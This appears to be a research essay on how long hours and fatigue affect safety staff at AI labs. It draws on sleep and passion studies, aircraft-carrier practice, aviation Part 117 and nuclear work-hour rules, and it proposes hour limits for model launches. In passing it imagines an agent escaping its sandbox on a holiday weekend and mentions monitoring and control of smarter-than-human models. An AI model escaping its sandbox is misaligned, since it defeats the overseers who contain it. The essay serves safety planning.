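Long hours could waste a lot of work in a field with many dead ends if they make researchers slower to notice that a method is failing. Suppose one researcher works 70 hours a week and takes eight weeks to realise that her method can't work, while another works 50 hours a week and realises it after four. The first has spent 560 hours on the method and the second 200.

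Salamon's answer to the emergency argument depends on how long the emergency will last and how well people know what to do about it. Skipping a night's sleep may make sense if everything depends on the next five hours, but not if it depends on the next year. Someone who knows exactly what will fix a problem can also reasonably sacrifice more than someone still trying to understand it. Salamon thought people had a poor understanding of how to make AI safe, and that most of those burning themselves out might do at least as much good by building general abilities.

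Since 2022, powerful AI has come to look closer, and labs now have specific jobs that staff know how to do, such as hardening sandboxes and extending monitoring to every test. Both changes strengthen the case for working intensely on those jobs. They strengthen it less for research into how to control models smarter than people, which is still poorly understood.

In *A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026), Elias Schmied argues that people who push themselves very hard are worse at noticing if their safety work is doing harm, for example by giving false reassurance or speeding up AI development. They have more reason to believe that their work is useful and less time to question it.

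Suppose each of a researcher's projects has a 60% chance of doing good and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, so a unit of her work has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If she pushes herself, she gets 20% more done but chooses slightly worse projects, which have a 55% chance of doing good. The expected value of her work falls to 1.2 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.12. If her projects had started with a 90% chance of doing good, the same 20% gain in output and five-point drop in that chance would have raised the value slightly, from 0.8 to 0.84. Pushing hard therefore makes most sense for work that is almost certainly useful.

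Schmied offers little evidence that effort distorts judgement this much, and concedes that the arguments for trying even harder may be stronger. A commenter on *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*, a forum post in favour of sustainable effort, raises another objection and asks whether nobody should plan for the shortest timelines. Somebody probably should, but even a person certain that only a year remained would have good reason to sleep, because attention gets measurably worse within two weeks of short nights.

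### How commitment can weaken care

Commitment to a mission can affect judgement even in people who sleep well. The psychologist Robert Vallerand distinguishes harmonious passion, in which people love an activity but can put it down, from obsessive passion, in which they feel they have to keep going. In one of his team's studies, cyclists who kept riding through the Quebec winter, when icy roads make cycling dangerous, had scored higher on obsessive passion than those who stopped. In a later study of nurses, obsessive passion was associated with more conflict between work and the rest of life, which in turn was associated with burnout. Harmonious passion seemed to protect against burnout.

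Both kinds of passion can produce a 70-hour week, so a manager can't use timesheets to tell them apart. The manager would learn more from how people react when a project should stop. An evaluator who can step away from her work will find it easier to abandon a test she spent a month building.

Passion also changes how other people treat a worker. In experiments published by Jae Yun Kim and colleagues in 2020, participants thought it more acceptable to ask someone for unpaid extra work if they believed that person was passionate about the job. They tended to assume that passionate workers would have volunteered anyway and that the work was its own reward. The participants were judging descriptions of workers, while real managers face the consequences of their decisions. Still, a manager at an AI lab could easily put off hiring another evaluator because the current ones seem happy to work weekends.

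Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson found more mixed results among zookeepers they interviewed and surveyed for a 2009 paper. Those who saw the job as a calling were more willing to give up pay, free time and comfort for it, but they also held their zoos to higher standards and watched managers more closely for failures to meet them. A sense of calling can therefore make people both easier to exploit and more likely to object.

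Whether mission-driven intensity is compatible with careful safety work at an AI lab may depend on what the staff think the mission is. A zookeeper's duty is to the animals, so a manager who neglects them is plainly in the wrong. But if an evaluator at an AI lab believes that her company must reach powerful AI before less careful rivals do, a delayed launch can look like a setback for safety. She then has a moral reason, as well as a career one, to treat an ambiguous result as harmless. NASA's staff also believed in their mission, but the engineers' warnings still did not reach the people who decided to launch Challenger.

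### Intense and careful work on aircraft carriers

Aircraft carrier operations are strong evidence that intense work can also be careful. In the 1980s Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, studied American carriers as examples of what researchers now call high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. Crews land a jet about once a minute on a short, moving deck, often at night. Many are barely out of their teens, and the crew changes constantly.

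Several practices help explain the good record. Different people watch the same landing and listen to the same radio channels, so one can catch what another misses. Crews train for months before a deployment. Sailors take turns on watch, and eventually another ship relieves theirs. Anyone on the flight deck, however junior, can stop a landing.

Reporting a mistake can also earn praise. A sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson once reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and they commended the sailor at a ceremony the next day. An evaluator whose doubt delays a launch should be able to expect similar treatment.

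AI labs have some of these practices. OpenAI, for example, has layered monitoring, outside assessors and a rule that on-call staff should pause a run when in doubt. Carrier crews' training is harder to copy, because they repeat much the same landing thousands of times, while each new model may fail in a new way.

Staff rotation seems to be the most obvious thing missing from a lab in a sprint. Neither Toby Pohlen's account of the first Grok launch nor Calvin French-Owen's account of Codex describes a second team that took over while the first one slept. A lab could pay for a second team, although few people know enough about a new model to replace its builders or testers at short notice.

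The researchers chose carriers partly for their good record, so carriers show that such work is possible but not that it is common. Other US Navy ships have done worse. In 2017, two destroyers collided with merchant ships in separate accidents that killed 17 sailors, and investigators cited poor training and fatigue, among other problems. An earlier Navy study had found that sailors were on duty an average of 108 hours a week. Destroyer crews presumably believed in their mission as much as carrier crews did, which suggests that safety depends more on the safeguards than on dedication.

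### Which work suits a hard push

The evidence on sleep, deadlines and review suggests that intensity suits some safety work much better than other work.

| Work | A short push that staff choose | Long hours that managers impose |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory research | Can help when someone has a promising idea and wants to keep going | Tends to narrow the ideas people try |
| Incident response | Often necessary, preferably with a fresh team to take over | Leaves nobody rested for the next incident |
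| Reading code and transcripts | Risky after short nights, even if the reader feels fine | The worst fit, because attention declines and nobody sees what readers miss |
| Release decisions | Seldom necessary, because managers can move the date | Adds pressure to approve a launch so that everyone can rest |

It can be hard to tell whether staff have chosen to take part in a sprint. People may volunteer at first but feel unable to stop by the fifth week because all their colleagues are still working long hours. A simple test is whether people who go home at six get worse performance reviews for it.

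A comment on *Hiking*, a forum post about sustainable work, compares trying to do good with an endurance hunt, in which people sometimes run at full speed and sometimes walk or stop. This comparison suits safety work better than a sprint or a marathon does, because nobody knows where the finish is. It also implies that a team should save enough energy to work intensely when it has to, such as when an agent escapes its sandbox on a holiday weekend.

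### Employees who want more time

Many AI staff agree that dangerous systems may be close but want to slow development in response. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned that AI may soon improve faster than people can understand or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

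The statement had more than 1,200 signatures the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed, later put the number at about 1,337. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate pause, and the statement does not mention working hours. But some of the personal comments published with it are directly relevant to careful work. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that margins for error would become "increasingly small". Matthew Rahtz, who works at Google and had spent three years evaluating models' abilities, called the recent pace "a shock".

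A delay across all the labs could add much more safety work than longer hours would. At the munitions workers' rate, a safety team that went from 50 to 60 hours a week for two years would gain about three weeks' work at the old pace. Even at the call-centre rate, it would gain only about four months' work. A six-month delay would add more than either, without tiring anyone. Overwork may appeal to frightened people partly because they can choose to stay late but can't arrange a delay on their own.

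The signatories included senior leaders such as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an OpenAI statement accepting that the world might at some point need to pace AI development. In September Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

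By November this apparent agreement looked weaker. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

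The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) summarises the same report as a split between ordinary researchers and executives over how fast AI should develop, but the division is less neat than that. In Mills's account, some researchers think the problems are fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models. Some executives have also called for a slowdown, though their companies have kept building more powerful systems.

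*AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of the most sought-after researchers who openly challenge executives and may be able to obstruct deals their companies want. A junior evaluator has much less influence. If she works weekends because she believes her results could stop a bad launch, she has little reason to continue once she suspects executives would launch anyway.

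## Aviation fatigue rules as a model for AI labs

The law limits how long an airline pilot may work, even if she wants to continue, whereas an evaluator at an AI lab depends mostly on her managers to protect her from overwork. The UN aviation agency, ICAO, supports two ways of managing fatigue, according to its *Fatigue Management*. Governments can set fixed limits on duty time, or they can approve an airline's own fatigue risk management system (FRMS), which uses data to measure and control fatigue.

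### Fixed limits for pilots

The American limits for passenger airlines, known as Part 117, are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight and Duty Limitations and Rest Requirements* (2022). They mainly restrict the flight duty period, which starts when a pilot reports for work and ends when the crew parks the aircraft after the last flight. The maximum depends on the time of day, because people are sleepier at night, and on the number of flights, because take-offs and landings are the most demanding parts of the job. These are some of the limits for a crew with no spare pilots:

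| Start of duty | One flight | Four flights | Seven or more flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 3:59 a.m. | 9 hours | 9 hours | 9 hours |
| 5:00 to 5:59 a.m. | 12 hours | 12 hours | 10.5 hours |
| 7:00 to 11:59 a.m. | 14 hours | 13 hours | 11.5 hours |
| 5:00 to 9:59 p.m. | 12 hours | 11 hours | 9 hours |

If Elon Musk's 36-hour push to launch Grok had been a flight duty starting with his 1:30 a.m. text, it would have had to end by 10:30 that morning.

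Before each duty period, a pilot must have 10 hours off, including a chance to sleep for 8 uninterrupted hours. She must also have 30 consecutive hours off each week. She can't be on flight duty for more than 60 hours in any 7 days or 190 hours in any 28 days, so after three 60-hour weeks she would have only 10 hours left for the fourth. Before every flight, she must "affirmatively state" that she is fit for duty.

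If something unexpected happens before take-off, the captain and the airline can agree to extend a duty period by up to two hours. An airline that exceeds the limit by more than 30 minutes must report the overrun to the government within 10 days. If the cause was within the airline's control, the airline must also say what it will do to prevent a repeat.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted Part 117 after a Colgan Air plane crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people. The first officer had travelled overnight from Seattle to reach her base, and the captain had slept in the crew room at the airport. But the FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012) acknowledges that accident investigators did not name fatigue as a cause, though they recommended action on it. Part 117 still lets pilots commute across the country in their time off.

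The FAA dropped two of its proposals because it found them too costly or impractical. One would have made airlines check for themselves whether pilots were fit to fly. The other would have required actual duty periods to match the schedule at least 95% of the time. A rule like the second would be especially useful at AI labs, because a company whose sprints always overrun has a planning problem that limits on individual shifts can't fix.

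### How an FRMS works

An airline that wants to exceed the fixed limits must show the FAA that its FRMS is at least as safe. Suppose it wants to operate a night flight that would keep pilots on duty an hour longer than the table allows. The process might go like this:

1. The airline enters the planned schedule into a mathematical model of sleep pressure and the body clock, which predicts how alert the pilots will be when they land.
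2. If the prediction is poor, the airline changes the plan, for example by adding a third pilot or moving the departure.
3. On trial flights, pilots wear wrist monitors that estimate their sleep, rate their own sleepiness and take short vigilance tests before landing.
4. The airline compares the results with those from a similar flight within the normal limits.
5. If the regulator approves the new flight, the airline keeps monitoring fatigue and changes the schedule if it gets worse.

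The fatigue models predict averages, so they work better for comparing schedules than for judging one person. A model given only Calvin French-Owen's working hours during the Codex sprint would not have accounted for his newborn baby.

NLR, a Dutch aerospace research institute, describes fixed limits on working hours as a single line of defence and a fatigue risk management system (FRMS) as several. Each line of defence is a slice in James Reason's Swiss cheese model of accidents. But American accident investigators think an FRMS should complement fixed limits, not replace them. This seems right, because an airline that measures its own crews' fatigue has an interest in finding that its schedules are safe.

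An FRMS also depends on pilots reporting when they are tired. Part 117 requires a system for reporting fatigue, and an airline can't keep a pilot on duty once she has said she is too tired to continue. Under international guidance, airlines should not punish people for honest reports.

### Tired pilots within the limits

It is hard to show that Part 117 prevents crashes, because they were already very rare. No American airline had another crash on the scale of Colgan's until January 2025, when a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington. But almost five of those years passed before the rule took effect in January 2014. A few months before that, regulators had also started requiring new airline pilots to have much more flying experience.

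Studies of fatigue suggest that fixed limits on duty hours are not enough. A 2019 study for the European Union's aviation safety agency found that crews working under European limits were often very tired on night flights, and concluded that the limits alone did not prevent this.

A 2022 review by Madeline Sprajcer and colleagues found few studies of complete fatigue risk management systems (FRMS), but individual parts, such as mathematical models and performance monitoring, had improved measures of fatigue and safety. The reviewers thought complete systems would probably work too, but that companies with a weak safety culture or few resources might struggle to run them. A lab that neglects safety, as former employees say xAI did, would probably do better with fixed limits on working hours.

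Many pilots don't report fatigue. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, collected surveys in 2012 and concluded that 70% to 80% of tired pilots would not file a report or declare themselves unfit to fly, for fear of discipline or stigma. Unions want shorter hours, so they may emphasise the worst results. But if even half of tired pilots stay silent, an airline that measures fatigue by counting reports will greatly underestimate it.

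Airlines can also pressure crews without breaking any rule. In 2022, József Váradi, the head of the budget airline Wizz Air, told staff in a video that too many people were calling in sick because of fatigue, and that "sometimes it is required to take the extra mile". Wizz Air replied that the clip lacked context and that he had not meant compromising safety. But a junior pilot who hears this from her chief executive may well hesitate to report fatigue.

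### The cargo exemption

Part 117 doesn't apply to cargo-only flights, although their pilots often work at night and get just as tired. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) left these flights out because of the cost. It first estimated that covering them would cost $306 million, while preventing one fatal cargo crash would be worth $20 million to $33 million. After the FAA found errors in that analysis and redid it, *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2014) put the cost at about $452 million and the benefits at $3 million to $10 million.

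Even for passenger flights, the FAA's main estimate of the rule's benefits was $376 million, slightly less than its $390 million cost. The agency justified the rule by citing benefits it could not quantify.

In August 2013, a UPS cargo plane crashed before dawn in Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots. On the cockpit recording, they complained that the new rest rules didn't cover them. Investigators listed the first officer's fatigue as a contributing factor but blamed it partly on how she had used her time off, which duty-hour limits don't control.

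The exemption is defensible if fatigue rules should depend on how many people a tired pilot could kill. By the same logic, rules for AI labs should depend on how much harm a model could do to the public. A fatigue rule that cost AI companies $20 million a year would break even if it reduced the yearly chance of a $20 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points. Nobody knows whether the real effect would be ten times larger or ten times smaller, so a cost-benefit analysis could easily favor or oppose the rule.

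### The nuclear rule

American nuclear power plants are a closer comparison to AI labs than airlines are, because much of the work is watching screens, maintaining equipment and deciding whether an alarm is real. *Work hours*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, limits covered workers to 16 hours of work in any 24 hours, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any 7 days. They must normally have 10 hours off between shifts and 34 consecutive hours off in any 9 days. Over longer periods, a plant can either guarantee a minimum number of days off or keep each worker's average to at most 54 hours a week.

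The average became an option in 2011. According to the Federal Register (2011), the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, had complained that the rule on days off impeded "many safety-beneficial practices" and made workers' lives worse.

The rule also allows something much like a sprint. When a plant shuts down a reactor to refuel or repair it, the long-term limits don't apply to work on the shutdown for the first 60 days. During that time, a maintenance worker needs only one day off a week, so she could work six 12-hour shifts, or 72 hours, the same as China's 996 schedule. Similar rules at an AI lab would allow fairly heavy crunch for a couple of months, but not 90-hour weeks.

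A plant can waive the limits for a particular worker only to deal with a threat to safety or security, not to get the reactor running again on schedule. *Waivers and exceptions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also requires a supervisor to assess the worker face to face no more than four hours before the extra work begins. The supervisor must consider the time of day and the worker's hours over at least the past 14 days, and the plant must record its reasons for the waiver.

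Under the rule, the number of waivers granted by plants fell from 3,800 in 2010 to 338 in 2015, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission analysis cited in *Managing Nuclear Worker Fatigue* (Lochbaum, 2017). In 2000, when the limits were only guidelines, some plants had each issued more than 7,500. This is good evidence that plants could operate within the limits once they had to, though it doesn't show that workers made fewer mistakes.

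In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* proposed to stop requiring annual reports on waivers and fatigue, partly because there were so few waivers. Plants would still keep the records for inspectors. The change would save some paperwork but make it harder for outsiders to notice if waivers started to rise again.

The rule covers people who operate, maintain or guard important equipment, but not those whose only job is to check the quality of others' work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered a fatigue rule for these quality checkers but dropped the idea in 2015, according to its *Fitness-for-Duty Programs* (2015). A rule with a similar gap at an AI lab would leave out many of the evaluators.

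### Laws on working hours

Ordinary employment law does much less to limit fatigue at AI labs. No federal law in the United States caps the hours of adult office workers. Employers must pay many workers extra for overtime, but well-paid software engineers and researchers are usually exempt.

The European Union limits the working week to an average of 48 hours, usually measured over up to four months. It also requires 11 hours' rest a day and at least one day off a week. Countries can let individual workers opt out of the 48-hour limit and can exempt senior managers and others who control their own time. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, kept similar rules after it left the EU.

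Because the 48-hour limit is an average, it allows sprints even for people who haven't opted out. With 11 hours' rest a day and one day off a week, an engineer can work six 13-hour days, or 78 hours. If she does that for three weeks and works 40 hours in each of the other 14, she averages about 47 hours a week. The daily rest requirement protects her sleep more than the 48-hour limit does.

Chinese law already limited overtime to 36 hours a month when the Supreme People's Court and the labour ministry publicised a case about 996 in August 2021. A courier company had dismissed a worker who refused the schedule, and an arbitration panel awarded him 8,000 yuan, or about $1,200. The court declared the schedule illegal, but since the overtime limit already existed, the "ban" was mostly a warning that the authorities might enforce it. Someone on a 996 schedule with two hours of breaks a day works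 60 hours a week, 20 more than the standard week, and passes the monthly overtime limit in the second week.

These laws exist mainly to protect workers. An opt-out makes some sense if the worker bears the risk, but much less if her mistakes could hurt other people. Pilots, whose mistakes could hurt passengers, can't opt out of Part 117.

### Rules that AI labs already have

OpenAI's rules of November 2026 share some features with aviation's. Besides the staged safety reviews, they call for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that the risks are acceptable. A central system can halt running jobs, so an engineer working at four in the morning does not have to find the right server to stop a dangerous one.

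None of these rules, as OpenAI has described them, limits the hours of the people who write the safety cases or carry out the reviews. A safety case would be a natural place to record how much time the testers had and how many hours they had been working.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to dealing with overwork. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to promote a healthy risk culture and to give the people who manage severe risks enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including staff who feel able to challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys showing that people are comfortable raising concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter, but Meta refused.

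The code sets no limit on working hours. A regulator could reasonably argue that a company whose evaluators work 80 hours a week does not employ enough of them, but "enough" is much harder to enforce than a numerical limit.

No frontier AI developer appears to publish a limit on hours for the people who test, monitor or approve its models. Google has published similar guidance for the engineers who keep its online services running. Its 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* recommends that they spend no more than a quarter of their time on call and handle no more than two incidents per 12-hour shift. It also recommends at least eight engineers for a single-site team that always has two people on call. The advice is about keeping websites working, but it shows that a large AI developer can plan on-call work around what people can handle.

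### A worked example for a model launch

An AI lab could combine parts of the aviation and nuclear rules:

| Subject | Possible rule for a model launch |
|---|---|
| Roles | The rules cover anyone who changes a safeguard, runs or interprets final safety tests, monitors models or approves a release |
| Signing off | Nobody approves a release after more than 60 hours of work in the past 7 days, or with less than 10 hours off since the last shift |
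| Second reviewer | Someone who has not taken part in the sprint checks the most important code and results |
| Monitoring | Shifts last no more than 12 hours, with no more than three nights in a row |
| Waivers | A manager outside the launch team can waive a limit for an emergency, but not to meet a launch date |
| Incident reports | Each report gives the hours that those involved had been awake and had worked in the past 14 days |
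| Launch date | The launch moves back a day for every day that the final tests start late |

Whether the limits cover someone depends on their work, not their job title, as at nuclear plants. A researcher exploring a new idea could work as late as she liked, but the limits would apply once she started changing the monitoring code. The numbers come from other industries, so a lab should treat them as a starting point. Sixty hours is a generous limit for someone making an important decision.

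The launch date probably matters most. Suppose six evaluators have planned ten eight-hour working days of final tests, 480 hours in total, but the model arrives three working days late.

| Response | Each evaluator's working day | Testing completed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the launch date and all the tests | 11.4 hours | 480 hours |
| Keep the launch date and 8-hour days | 8 hours | 336 hours |
| Move the launch by three days | 8 hours | 480 hours |

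The first option comes to 57 hours in a five-day week, which is within both the aviation limit of 60 hours and the nuclear limit of 72. A lab that copied only those limits could still overwork its evaluators. If it imposed a stricter limit without moving the launch, it would lose 30% of the testing. To avoid both overwork and lost testing, it has to decide in advance that the launch date will move, which is easier to do months before a launch than on the Friday before it.

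A second reviewer helps most if she is rested. Suppose, as before, that a tired reviewer misses 30% of defects and a rested one misses 10%. If the reviewers work independently, two tired reviewers would let 9% of defects through, while one tired and one rested reviewer would let 3% through. The lab would need to train the second reviewer before the sprint, because someone who doesn't know the code will miss defects even when rested.

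Monitoring around the clock takes 14 twelve-hour shifts a week. Four people could cover them by averaging 42 hours each, but that leaves no allowance for holidays or illness. A lab with offices in London and San Francisco could avoid most night work. The London office could work from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., and the San Francisco office could take over at 8 p.m. London time, which is usually noon in San Francisco, and work until midnight.

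People who are awake and at work also have an advantage over people who sleep beside a pager, because someone woken from deep sleep is often groggy for about half an hour. OpenAI's rule gives staff 30 minutes to establish that an alarm is false.

### Objections

There is no agreed way to measure fatigue in research. The vigilance test detects lapses of attention, but it can't predict whether an evaluator will misjudge an ambiguous result. This is a serious problem for an FRMS at an AI lab, because there would be no accepted standard of safety for it to match. It is less of a problem for fixed limits, because they don't depend on measuring fatigue. Part 117 restricts hours and requires rest without measuring how tired each pilot is, and the FAA dropped the idea of making airlines assess their pilots. A lab could start with fixed limits and use planted defects to find out whether they are strict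 enough.

Fatigue rules are harder to apply to work done at home. An engineer can change a safeguard from home, whereas a pilot can't fly a plane from there. The nuclear rule lets plants leave unscheduled off-site work, such as advice by telephone, out of their count of work hours if it takes no more than about 30 minutes in any one break. That exception suits a control room much better than an AI lab, where people could do much of their work after going home.

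A lab could count hours from computer logs, but the logs would miss time spent thinking and reading, and staff may resent the surveillance. Some would also find ways around it, like the consultants in Erin Reid's study who pretended to work all hours. It might be better to ask people to declare their hours and sleep before they sign off a release, and to let them hand over the decision without explaining why. Some would lie, as some pilots surely do. But they would have to choose to lie, whereas people who are never asked may not consider whether they are too tired.

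Labs will also object that they can't accept delays while their rivals keep working. Airlines compete fiercely too, but Part 117 applies to all American passenger airlines, so none gains an advantage by overworking its pilots. A lab that adopted such limits alone would face delays that its rivals didn't. This is a good reason to put the limits in a law or an industry code, but not a convincing reason to do nothing until then. Most of the rules in the table cover a small share of a lab's staff, and companies have recently accepted delays much longer than three days, such as OpenAI's pauses.

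The hardest objection to answer is that limits on hours may only shift the pressure elsewhere. If evaluators must run the same number of tests in fewer hours, each hour gets busier, as happened when some hospitals shortened doctors' shifts. If the launch date depends on when testing starts, managers will push the engineers who train the model to finish sooner, and those engineers may tire and leave more defects in it. A lab could also give the extra work to contractors the rules don't cover.

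The nuclear rule offers a partial remedy by requiring each plant to review its workers' hours and waivers once a year and judge whether it has enough staff for every covered job. An AI lab could hold a similar review after each launch and include contractors and the engineers who train the model. If the evaluators kept to their limits but the training team worked 80 hours a week to deliver the model on time, the lab would see this in the review before setting the next launch date.
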